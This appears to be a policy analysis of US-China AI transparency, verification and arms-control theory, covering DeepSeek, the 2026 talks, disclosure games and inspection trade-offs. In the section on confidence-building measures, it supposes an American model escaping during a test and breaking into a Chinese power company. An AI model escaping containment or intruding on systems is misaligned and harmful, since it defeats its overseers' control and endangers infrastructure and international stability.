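DeepSeek had been fairly open. In May 2024 it released a model so cheap that it started a price war in China. That November it offered the public a preview of its reasoning model, and the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. On 26 December it released V3, the model underneath R1, with its weights and a long technical report. According to the report, training used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.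 An analyst who had read all this would have expected something like R1, without knowing exactly how good it would be.

Outsiders couldn't learn how many chips the company owned or how much it had spent in total. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, far more than the number in the report. Some of the alarm came from comparing the $5.6 million cost of one training run with American companies' entire budgets.

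Specialists were less surprised than investors and politicians. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that V3 was the real innovation and that his company had noticed it when it came out. He judged it close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual fall in prices. Amodei was arguing for stricter chip controls and had an interest in playing down the idea that they had failed, but his estimate of the gap is close to Epoch AI's later average. Jason Ross Arnold, the critic of MAIM, treats DeepSeek as a sign that rivals can't see algorithmic progress, but it is at least as much a sign that they don't always read what the other side has published.

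Whether the surprise made anyone race faster is harder to say. There is some evidence that it did:

- President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would "pull up some releases".
- In February Xi Jinping met Chinese technology executives, including Liang. A week later Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten.

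But much of the American acceleration had already started. Microsoft announced early that January that it would spend $80 billion on data centres in its financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres, the day after R1 came out and almost a week before the markets reacted. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but Altman had said two weeks earlier that it was a couple of weeks away. And in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which a government still alarmed by DeepSeek probably would not have done.

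So DeepSeek probably brought a few American releases forward and encouraged Chinese investment, but the effect on American spending is hard to find.

The episode also counts against the simplest argument for transparency, which is that it reassures rivals who would otherwise assume the worst. Anyone could download R1 and check how good it was, and this evidence caused the alarm because many Americans had assumed that China was well behind.

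### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but announced no agreement. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again. In September, Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a regular dialogue and a way to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan reports that Bessent said "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important.

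China's commerce ministry described the same contacts more modestly, saying that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the governments announced that they would set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes both in one of its eight items and doesn't mention transparency. China's account of the leaders' meeting refers to preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

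The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for AI while his officials discussed them. China's foreign ministry welcomed more talks with Washington but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

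On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to have a direct way of warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

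When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. That account doesn't mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

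The November exchange may not have produced anything else, or even taken place as a separate meeting. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as due that month, and neither government appears to have published any results by early December. The main reported outcome is therefore a promise about military AI that one side described in a television interview. The promise, the dialogue and the channel all lack verification. The promise would also be hard to check, since a weapon with a human operator can look exactly like one without.

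### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan, an American scholar of international security, sees the talks as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that they are less likely to enter a conflict by accident. She thinks people should not judge the talks as arms control, since they don't limit what either country may build or change which one is ahead.

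The United States and the Soviet Union used many confidence-building measures. Important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, so in 1963 they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In 1975 they and 33 other countries agreed at Helsinki to give 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops, so that neighbours would not mistake an exercise for an invasion. Nobody had a right to check until 1986, when the same countries agreed in Stockholm to admit foreign inspectors at short notice, up to three times a year, and to announce smaller exercises as well. Confidence-building can therefore lead to verification, but in this case it took 11 years.

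An AI incident channel would work more like the direct line of 1963. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Washington could give them a reason to wait. The incidents of July 2026 make this scenario plausible. Lonergan notes that China warned in 2021 that military AI could worsen strategic miscalculation.

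But a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message, so the message alone would not prove that the intrusion was an accident. It would be more believable if it came before the victim noticed the intrusion and included technical details that helped the victim stop it, because an attacker would rarely want to give those details away. The other government also has to answer, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. And a government may not want to report an accident if its rival could learn from the report what an unreleased model can do.

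Even a channel that worked perfectly would do little to reduce the larger uncertainty. China could learn through it that a particular intrusion was an accident, but not how many other models the United States had or how capable they were. The dialogue could help a little more if it covered testing. If both countries measured dangerous abilities in the same way, each could at least interpret the other's published results.

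### Talking as a way of spying

Some American supporters of the talks value them for what they reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the American embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

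She is probably right that American officials would learn something. Even guarded answers can show which risks worry the other side, which agencies are in charge and which questions its experts can't or won't answer. This is hard to learn from satellites or a downloaded model. Chinese officials can study the Americans in the same way.

But Chu's remarks give Chinese officials a good reason to say less, and American policy gives them other reasons for suspicion. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous"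 Chinese models. A request for more transparency can easily look to Beijing like part of an effort to keep China behind.

Each side could respond by sending diplomats who know little about the most advanced systems, which would protect its secrets but make the talks less useful. Testing methods are probably the easiest subject to start with. A government can explain how it checks whether a model helps people build biological weapons while keeping its own models' scores secret. It would still have to choose its examples carefully, because people could learn how to build such a weapon from a very detailed test.

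## What a verified statement reveals, and what refusing to make one reveals

Suppose the United States and China move beyond comparing test methods, and one proves to the other that its largest training run used less than X amount of computation. Even if the proof is perfect and reveals nothing else, the rival learns that upper limit, and whether this reassures it depends partly on how large its own training runs are.

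### The same fact in the hands of two rivals

Suppose the rival sorts possible training runs into five levels by size, each about three times as large as the one below, and thinks all five are equally likely. X is the bottom of level 4, so the proof rules out levels 4 and 5. The rival now gives each of the other three levels a one-in-three chance, and its average estimate falls from level 3 to level 2.

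The proof is good news for a rival at level 1, which had been allowing for a run about 81 times as large as its own and now knows the limit is about nine times. A rival at level 4, which had put its chance of being ahead at 60 per cent, learns from the same proof that it is certainly ahead. It might relax and spend longer on safety testing, or it might decide to press its advantage now.

Moving X changes both effects:

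| What the state proves | Rivals' average estimate | Chance that the state is ahead of a rival at level 1 | Chance that a rival at level 3 is ahead of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 80% | 40% |
| Run was below level 5 | 2.5 | 75% | 50% |
| Run was below level 4 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Run was below level 3 | 1.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Run was below level 2 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

When a country verifies that its AI capabilities fall below some threshold, a lower threshold does more to reassure a weak rival, but it also makes a mid-strength rival more confident that it is ahead. The mildest statement, which uses the highest threshold, reveals little and rules out only the worst case.

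### Computation, test scores and missing abilities

A cap on computation only loosely limits what a model can do, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. This suits a state that wants to keep its abilities vague, but it also means the same cap reassures rivals less each year.

A verified test score is better evidence that a model is capable than that it is harmless. If a state proves that its model scored 80 per cent on a hard test, the model can do at least that well, since nobody can fake a high score on questions they haven't seen. Proof that a model scored only 20 per cent shows much less, because the developer may have held the model back or tested it without the right tools.

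The inspector also has to know that the tested model is the one the state trained and uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that developers' self-reported results provide "very little confidence". It describes a better method, in which a secure area of the chip computes a fingerprint of the model during training, testing and use, and checks that the fingerprints match. The paper estimated that this method was one to four years away and said it was unclear whether existing chips were secure enough.

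Rivals would probably most like to verify that a state lacks a dangerous ability, for instance that none of its models can break into a well-defended network unaided. This claim is also the hardest to prove, because it covers every model the state has, with every tool and every way of prompting it, and a few weeks of further training could make it false. Rivals who believed it would have less reason to fear the state, but also less reason to hesitate before attacking it.

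Several verified statements together can reveal more than a state intended. Suppose a state proves that a training run used less than a certain amount of computation, and later proves that the resulting model scored 80 per cent on a test. A rival can then estimate how much ability the state gets from a given amount of computation, and so how good its algorithms are. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists other facts that special chip hardware might certify, including the amount of training data, the number of parameters and the amount of reinforcement learning. A rival that had all of these would know much about how the model was trained.

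The method of proof can also reveal more than the claim being proved. As of early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, a leading family of zero-knowledge proofs did not keep a model's architecture confidential, so a state using one would also reveal how it had designed the model.

### How silence becomes an answer

A state can try to avoid all this by proving nothing, but two economists showed in 1981 why that may not work. One of them, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee, but he can say as little as he likes. If he labels a box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he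 leaves the box unlabeled, they conclude that it is empty.

The same reasoning applies to the five levels. Suppose states want to look strong, each can prove its level without giving anything up, and everyone knows this.

1. If every state stays silent, rivals take each of them for the average, level 3. States at levels 4 and 5 do better by proving their level.
2. Silence now means level 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so states at level 3 prove theirs.
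3. The average of the silent states falls to 1.5, and states at level 2 speak up.
4. Only level 1 is left, and a state there gives itself away by saying nothing.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misreport them. No salesman has to accept less than he would get by revealing everything. Buyers who understand his motives are right on average, so salesmen as a group can't get more than full disclosure would bring them. Hiding facts therefore gains a salesman nothing, since he could get more only if another got less. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

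When states want to look harmless, disclosure starts with the least capable. States at level 1 prove their level first, then those at level 2, and so on until only states at level 5 stay silent. So a government that assumes the worst about a silent rival isn't necessarily paranoid. That assumption is correct if the rival could easily have proved that its training runs were small.

Verification can end ambiguity just by being available, even if no treaty requires anyone to use it. At present neither the United States nor China can prove that it has no larger training run somewhere, so neither learns much when the other offers no proof. Once a cheap and trusted method exists, each will have to explain why it isn't using it. A government that values ambiguity therefore has a reason to oppose developing good verification as well as using it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song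 and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, want verification to give each country more confidence that the other is keeping shared safety commitments. If such work succeeds, it will also make it harder for either country to stay silent about its capabilities.

The proposed channel for AI incidents could have a similar effect. If warnings through it became routine, Chinese officials might assume that a break-in without a warning was deliberate, even if nobody in Washington had noticed that an American system had escaped.

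### When rivals can't tell refusal from inability

Milgrom points out that his result assumes the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something, which a rival often can't do. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. In the version of the model in Jiang's lecture slides (2025, *Module 4*), a manager sometimes has no news, and investors can't distinguish that manager from one who is hiding bad news. The same mathematics applies to a state that may be unable to prove its claim.

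Suppose there are ten states, two at each capability level from 1 to 5, and all want to look strong. At each level, one state can prove its level and the other can't. The five that can't are silent, and their levels add up to 15. If the states at levels 1 and 2 that could prove their level also stay silent, the seven silent states have a total of 18, so rivals read silence as the average, about 2.57. States at levels 1 and 2 therefore stay silent because it makes them look stronger, while states at levels 3 to 5 look stronger by proving their level and do so if they can.

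Jiang gives the general rule as p(μ − y) = (1 − p)∫F(x)dx, with the integral running from the lowest level up to y. Here p is the chance that a state can't prove its level, μ is the average of all levels, F(x) is the share of states at or below x, and y is how rivals read silence. For the five levels it gives:

| Chance that proof is impossible | How rivals read silence | Levels that hide by choice |
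|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.94 | 1 and 2 |
| 50% | 2.57 | 1 and 2 |
| 25% | 2.18 | 1 and 2 |
| 10% | 1.71 | 1 |
| 0% | 1 | None gains by hiding |

Ambiguity would therefore fade gradually as verification of AI claims became more reliable, rather than disappear as soon as a method was invented. In this example, a country at level 2 can hide its level until the chance of being unable to prove anything falls below one in six.

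Spying can speed this up. If proof is impossible half the time but intelligence has already ruled out levels 4 and 5, rivals estimate a silent state's level at 1.75, so a state at level 2 now benefits from proving its level. Jiang notes a similar pattern among companies, which are more likely to release bad news after their competitors do.

The example reverses for states that want to look harmless. States at levels 1 to 3 prove their level if they can, those at levels 4 and 5 stay silent, and rivals assume a silent state is at level 3.43 on average. Rivals can't distinguish a state with a huge secret training run from an honest state that can't prove its level. If that honest state is at level 1, rivals will prepare for a state more than two levels higher. Iraq was in much the same position after it destroyed the evidence of its own disarmament.

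A state might deliberately remain unable to prove what its AI can do, for example by refusing to put monitoring devices in its data centres. This works only if rivals can believe it had another reason for refusing, such as a fear that the devices would give foreigners access. If the devices were cheap and safe to install, rivals would draw the same conclusion from a refusal to install them as from a refusal to provide proof.

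### Costs and mixed audiences

Disclosure can also do too much harm to be worthwhile. In a model that Jiang takes from a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia, everyone knows that the manager has news, but revealing it harms the firm. Suppose that capability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and that proving it does a state as much harm as looking 10 points weaker. States below 20 then stay silent, and rivals assume that a silent state has a capability of 10, the average for that group. A state at exactly 20 does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent. If the harm rises to 30 points, every state below 60 stays silent. If values follow a bell curve instead, harm equal to one standard deviation keeps about 68 per cent of firms silent.

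Disclosure can harm a state partly because inspectors learn other things during verification, some of which could help an attacker. Jiang links stiffer competition to greater harm from disclosure, and so to less disclosure. This is awkward for supporters of verification, because they most want states to be open when the race is close.

Unravelling also requires all states to want to look stronger, or all to want to look weaker. Real governments may want both at once. Suppose states at levels 1 and 2 want to look stronger, mainly to deter attack, while states at levels 4 and 5 fear sabotage and want to look weaker. If everyone stays silent, rivals assume level 3, and no state gains by proving its level. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, cite a theorem that explains this. Every state's level is revealed if the states' wishes to pass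 for one another never form a cycle. Here they do, because level 1 would like to pass for level 4 and level 4 would like to pass for level 1.

Showing the proof to only one audience may not help, for the same reason that Iraq could hardly have reassured Washington without Iran noticing.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds a related exception, which is that full disclosure doesn't have to follow when the other side would exploit a state that it fully understood. It also finds that a side can be worse off with evidence to show than with none, which gives governments another reason to be wary of new ways to prove their claims.

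### Proving less

One remedy is to prove only a coarse claim. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a developer could show that a training run met a set of requirements without revealing its exact size or test results. In the table of thresholds above, this would mean choosing a high X.

If the state chooses X, rivals can reason as Grossman's buyers do and conclude that the run was only just below X, since the state would otherwise have chosen a lower number. They couldn't draw that conclusion if both governments had agreed on X before either knew whether the next run would fall above or below it.

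Tests raise the same problem. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. So if a government that wants to look strong publishes its ten best scores out of 50, a sensible rival will assume that none of the other 40 is higher than the lowest one published. An agreed list of tests would prevent the government from choosing which scores to publish.

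Even an agreed threshold may not last. If the equipment can also prove that a run was below half of X, the rival can ask for that proof, and a refusal becomes informative again. The two governments would have to build equipment that can't prove anything more precise than the agreed threshold, or agree not to ask for more. Renewals are also a problem, because if a state proves every three months that it is below X and then stops, the rival can be fairly sure that it has exceeded X.

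### Exchanging facts

A government may be willing to prove something if its rival does the same. *Information Sharing in Contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2015) models two or more firms competing for a prize, each with private information about how much winning is worth. A firm deciding on its own always does better to keep this information secret. An agreement to share can work if the prize has a separate value for each firm, and the firms then compete less hard. If the prize is worth the same to all of them, they never reach an agreement, and sharing would make them compete harder.

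AI is partly like each of these. The United States and China would use advanced AI for some different purposes, but a lasting military advantage would be worth a great deal to either. If they are competing mainly for that advantage, exchanging estimates of its value could make both race faster.

When two governments exchange information, the one that goes first also risks getting nothing back. Each could hand over a cryptographically sealed fact, with both to be opened at the same time, but one could still refuse at the last moment. They could reduce the stakes by trading small pieces of information. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) models two sides that do this gradually and without a fixed end, with later disclosures compensating the other side for losses it has already taken. Having no fixed end probably helps, since a side that knew it was making the last disclosure would have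 little reason to make it.

Even a fair exchange of proofs may lead both states to behave more dangerously because of what they learn. If states at levels 5 and 2 swap proofs at the same instant, the level 2 state learns that it is far behind, and the level 5 state learns that it could probably win.

### Making disclosure depend on what the rival will do

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose that each side reveal its secret only if the other has committed to reveal its own and to act in an agreed way afterwards. In their main example, two countries are close to war over territory. Country 1 offers to split it, but doesn't know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack.

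In a hypothetical war, a weak army would win 30 per cent of the time and a strong one 70 per cent. Each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting, and Country 2 would lose another 15 per cent from an attack on the weak point.

- **Without inspections**, Country 1 thinks the army is probably weak and offers 20 per cent, the least that a weak country would accept. A strong Country 2 refuses and fights, expecting 70 − 10, or 60 per cent.
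- **With ordinary inspections**, Country 1 sees that the army is strong and offers 60 per cent, but also attacks the weak point. Country 2 ends up with 45 per cent, so it would rather keep the inspectors out and fight.
- **With conditional disclosure**, Country 2 admits inspectors only after Country 1 has bound itself to give a strong country 70 per cent and leave the weak point alone. Country 2 gets 70 per cent instead of 60, and Country 1 gets 30 instead of the 20 it could expect from a war.

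In their 2022 version, DiGiovanni and Clifton add that conditions would be unnecessary if Country 2 could prove its strength while hiding its weak point. Zero-knowledge proofs might allow that, but they wouldn't help a state whose strength is itself dangerous to reveal.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also use a contest from the work of Kovenock and colleagues that looks more like an arms race, because both sides pay what they bid and only the higher bidder wins. Each side's value for the prize, s, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, neither side reveals its value, and each bids s²/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the winner pays 0.32 and the loser wastes 0.18. With conditional disclosure, the side that values the prize less could bid nothing, and the other could win with a tiny bid. Before learning its rival's value, a side that values the prize at 0.8 could expect to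 gain about 0.64 this way, twice what it expects without disclosure.

To make such deals work, each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that examines the other's device before acting. If both would keep the bargain, both disclose and act as agreed. If one wouldn't, the other withholds its secret and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this arrangement can support any possible outcome in which each side expects to do at least as well as it could under punishment. That includes every outcome in which no side could do better without another doing worse.

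Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could wait for ever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, ε. A cheat can then gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 per cent, that is about 2 per cent of u.

No government can do this today. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their scheme needs a degree of mutual transparency and commitment that neither human institutions nor AI systems have. Each side would have to show that the program it handed over controls its actions, and a rival that read the program might find the secret in it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also argues that commitment schemes may be impractical if they require the parties to reveal source code. A president's promise not to exploit a weakness may not bind the next president,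 who will still know about it.

Forgetting would solve that last problem. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which generals inspect the weapons at each other's bases and negotiate, and a pill stops them from using what they saw if the talks fail. Software might come closer to this than people can. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of two AI negotiators in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but report only what the deal allows. If either tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

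Even a perfect box that deleted everything the negotiators saw would reveal whether they had reached a deal. Suppose it announces a deal only if the two states are within one level of each other on a five-level scale of AI capability. If it announces no deal, a state at level 5 learns that its rival is at level 3 or below, and a state at level 3 learns that its rival is at level 1 or level 5.

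## The security cost of being seen

An inspector who enters a data centre to check the size of a training run can also see where the power lines come in and who guards the doors. A state that agrees to verification therefore risks revealing details that would help in an attack. The verified claim may also give the inspector's government a reason to attack.

### How much monitoring a deal can bear

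Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, study the danger of letting inspectors see too much, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. Many rivals would be better off if they agreed to spend less on their armed forces, and the usual explanation for why they don't is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, since a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival look anywhere.

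In their model, a watcher faces a state that might arm. Each period runs as follows:

1. The watcher offers a settlement of their dispute or starts a costly conflict, which could be a war or an arms race.
2. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. Refusing the offer also leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it can secretly invest in weapons. This costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
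4. Everyone notices if the investment succeeds. If it fails, the watcher detects the attempt with probability τ. Monitors raise τ, but what they see may also help the watcher in a conflict.

A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what a state that cheats stands to lose. S is the value the two states save by avoiding conflict, the bracket is the chance that cheating is detected, and δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. On the right, W is what the state can expect once it has the new weapons, and V is what it can expect if the watcher punishes it.

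For a deal to be secure, the watching state must not gain more by exploiting what the monitors have seen than by keeping the deal. A deal fails if the watching state's payoff from attacking the monitored state, plus the monitored state's payoff from expelling the monitors and arming, exceeds the combined value of peace to both.

The requirements can clash, as in this invented example. Suppose peace is worth 10 in total and δ is 0.9. In a conflict without monitors, the watcher expects 5 and the other state 3. A newly armed state expects 8. An attempt to arm costs 0.2 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and spies alone catch 20 per cent of failed attempts.

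- If monitors learn nothing useful for a conflict, any detection rate above 48 per cent supports a deal.
- If each extra 10 percentage points of detection also shifts 0.1 of the expected value of a conflict to the watcher, the rate has to lie between 56 and 92 per cent.
- If each extra 10 points shifts 0.2, the watcher needs at least 70 per cent to deter cheating, but the other state is unsafe above 56 per cent. No deal is possible.

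The model also implies that if monitoring gave the watcher no advantage in a conflict, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that enough access would reveal any cheating, which is more plausible for a shipyard than for software that someone can copy to another building.

How quickly monitoring becomes dangerous depends on what else the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. Inspectors could check a ban on producing nuclear material by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning existing material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for work that is small, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing.

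### Battleships and bare cupboards

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties did not provide for inspections, because spies and newspapers were enough. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns.

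Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. A country with conscription could quickly call up trained men, and an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspectors could have tracked both, as the Allies had shown by supervising Germany's disarmament after 1918. France insisted on inspections, but Britain resisted them.

Britain wanted to hide its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know about it. Britain had promised in 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth. The Americans worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

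The case supports the theory well, because the same governments reached a deal when spies could check compliance but failed to reach one when they needed inspectors. But there were other obstacles besides the trade-off. France wanted to stay stronger than Germany, and Hitler took Germany out of the disarmament conference in 1933. Better inspections would not have resolved either problem.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how negotiators can make monitoring safer. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. In the second round of talks, from 1985, it proposed access to a single production site, with a radiation detector that could tell a banned missile from a permitted one. Both governments came to regard the security risk as mild.

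Mikhail Gorbachev had also just come to power, so better inspection methods may not be the whole explanation. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman herself argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by leadership changes can make arms control possible.

### Why AI is so hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two features of technologies with both civilian and military uses to explain why the trade-off is harsher for some than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military uses from the civilian ones. It determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It determines how much else an inspector might learn.

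| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since about 1970. The technology itself puts few obstacles in the way of a deal. | Warships and aircraft. States rely on spies or restrict where inspectors can go. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. | Armed drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control. |

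They tested this on 24 weapon technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost everything in the dead zone.

A technology can move between categories, as rockets did. In the early 1960s, Soviet and American nuclear missiles looked much like the rockets that launched satellites. By the 1970s, both countries kept missiles in underground silos at remote sites, while space rockets stood on open launch pads. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the two governments agreed to limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the later agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe think the visible difference between the rockets also mattered.

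In their 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. The same system might plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army. To find out which, inspectors might need to see its code, its training data and how its owner used it, all of which could reveal military and commercial secrets. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to inspect AI models the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites.

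This judgement is plausible, but it goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's historical evidence. The 2023 study left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is mostly what they expect AI to do. They also assume that inspectors would have to look at sensitive material directly, though privacy-preserving methods could reduce that need.

### Marking military AI

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments make military AI look different from civilian AI rather than keep trying to control AI in general. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on common standards. Military systems might carry cryptographic markers, run on special chips or separate networks, and record their reasoning in a form people can check. Members would share military AI only with countries that followed the rules.

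Companies might join because staying out could be expensive. Vaynman and Volpe cite the American chemical industry, which stood to lose $600 million a year if the United States stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies similarly want government contracts and access to foreign markets.

The proposal would help with weapons whose owners follow the rules. But a state that wanted to cheat would leave the marker off, so the lack of a marker wouldn't show that a system is civilian. Finding unmarked weapons would take audits, which would again risk showing inspectors too much. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that a cartel can work only if a secret lead would be short and bring limited advantages. Many governments would most want a deal when they expected a long lead with large advantages. A rival might also fear a general-purpose model even if its owner honestly described it as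 civilian.

### When states show secret weapons

A state can reveal a capability without letting in inspectors. According to Green and Long, a capability is most worth hiding if it is unique, meaning the state has no other way to do the same job, and if a rival could easily counter it. The state can more safely reveal a capability that it could replace and that the rival would be slow to counter.

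*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives an example of a capability kept secret and one revealed. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s, Canopy Wing, for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States kept the programme secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence messages. It had other ways to listen, and changing the Soviet communications would have been slow and expensive.

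Their main case is American tracking of Soviet submarines. An important class of Soviet submarine carried missiles with such a short range that the boats had to patrol fairly close to the American coast, according to USS Nautilus' *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III*. American submarines followed them and would have tried to sink them as they fired their first missiles. The United States kept this ability secret in the 1960s because the Soviet Union could respond by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed it, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. Cote, in *The Third Battle*, calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" of American anti-submarine warfare and the 1980s a period of "acoustic parity".

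*U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (Center for Naval Analyses, 1986) concludes, however, that American officials' public statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets. The Soviet Union could know that its submarines were in danger without knowing exactly how the Americans found them.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that Green and Long make concealing and revealing sound too much like opposites. A navy can show that its missiles hit ships at a certain distance without revealing how they work. Green and Long made a similar point in 2017, describing how the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false details about the technology. Holmes also warns that a very secret weapon may work badly in war because its users have never practised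 with it.

A crisis can also give a state reason to reveal a secret capability. CSIS identifies three such reasons: to avoid using force, to reduce the risk in a dangerous standoff, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

### An algorithm and a data centre

Suppose a laboratory discovers how to train a model with a third of the usual computing power. If its lead depends on this method, it has reason to keep the method secret, because the method would be hard to replace and a rival that understood it might copy it in weeks. Even announcing the saving without the method could shorten the lead, because foreign researchers would learn that such a method exists. If they would need 12 months to discover it unprompted but only four after the announcement, the laboratory would lose eight months of its lead.

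But the secret won't last long, because researchers change jobs and other laboratories work on the same problems. If a rival is about to make the discovery anyway, the state loses little by announcing it first and taking the credit.

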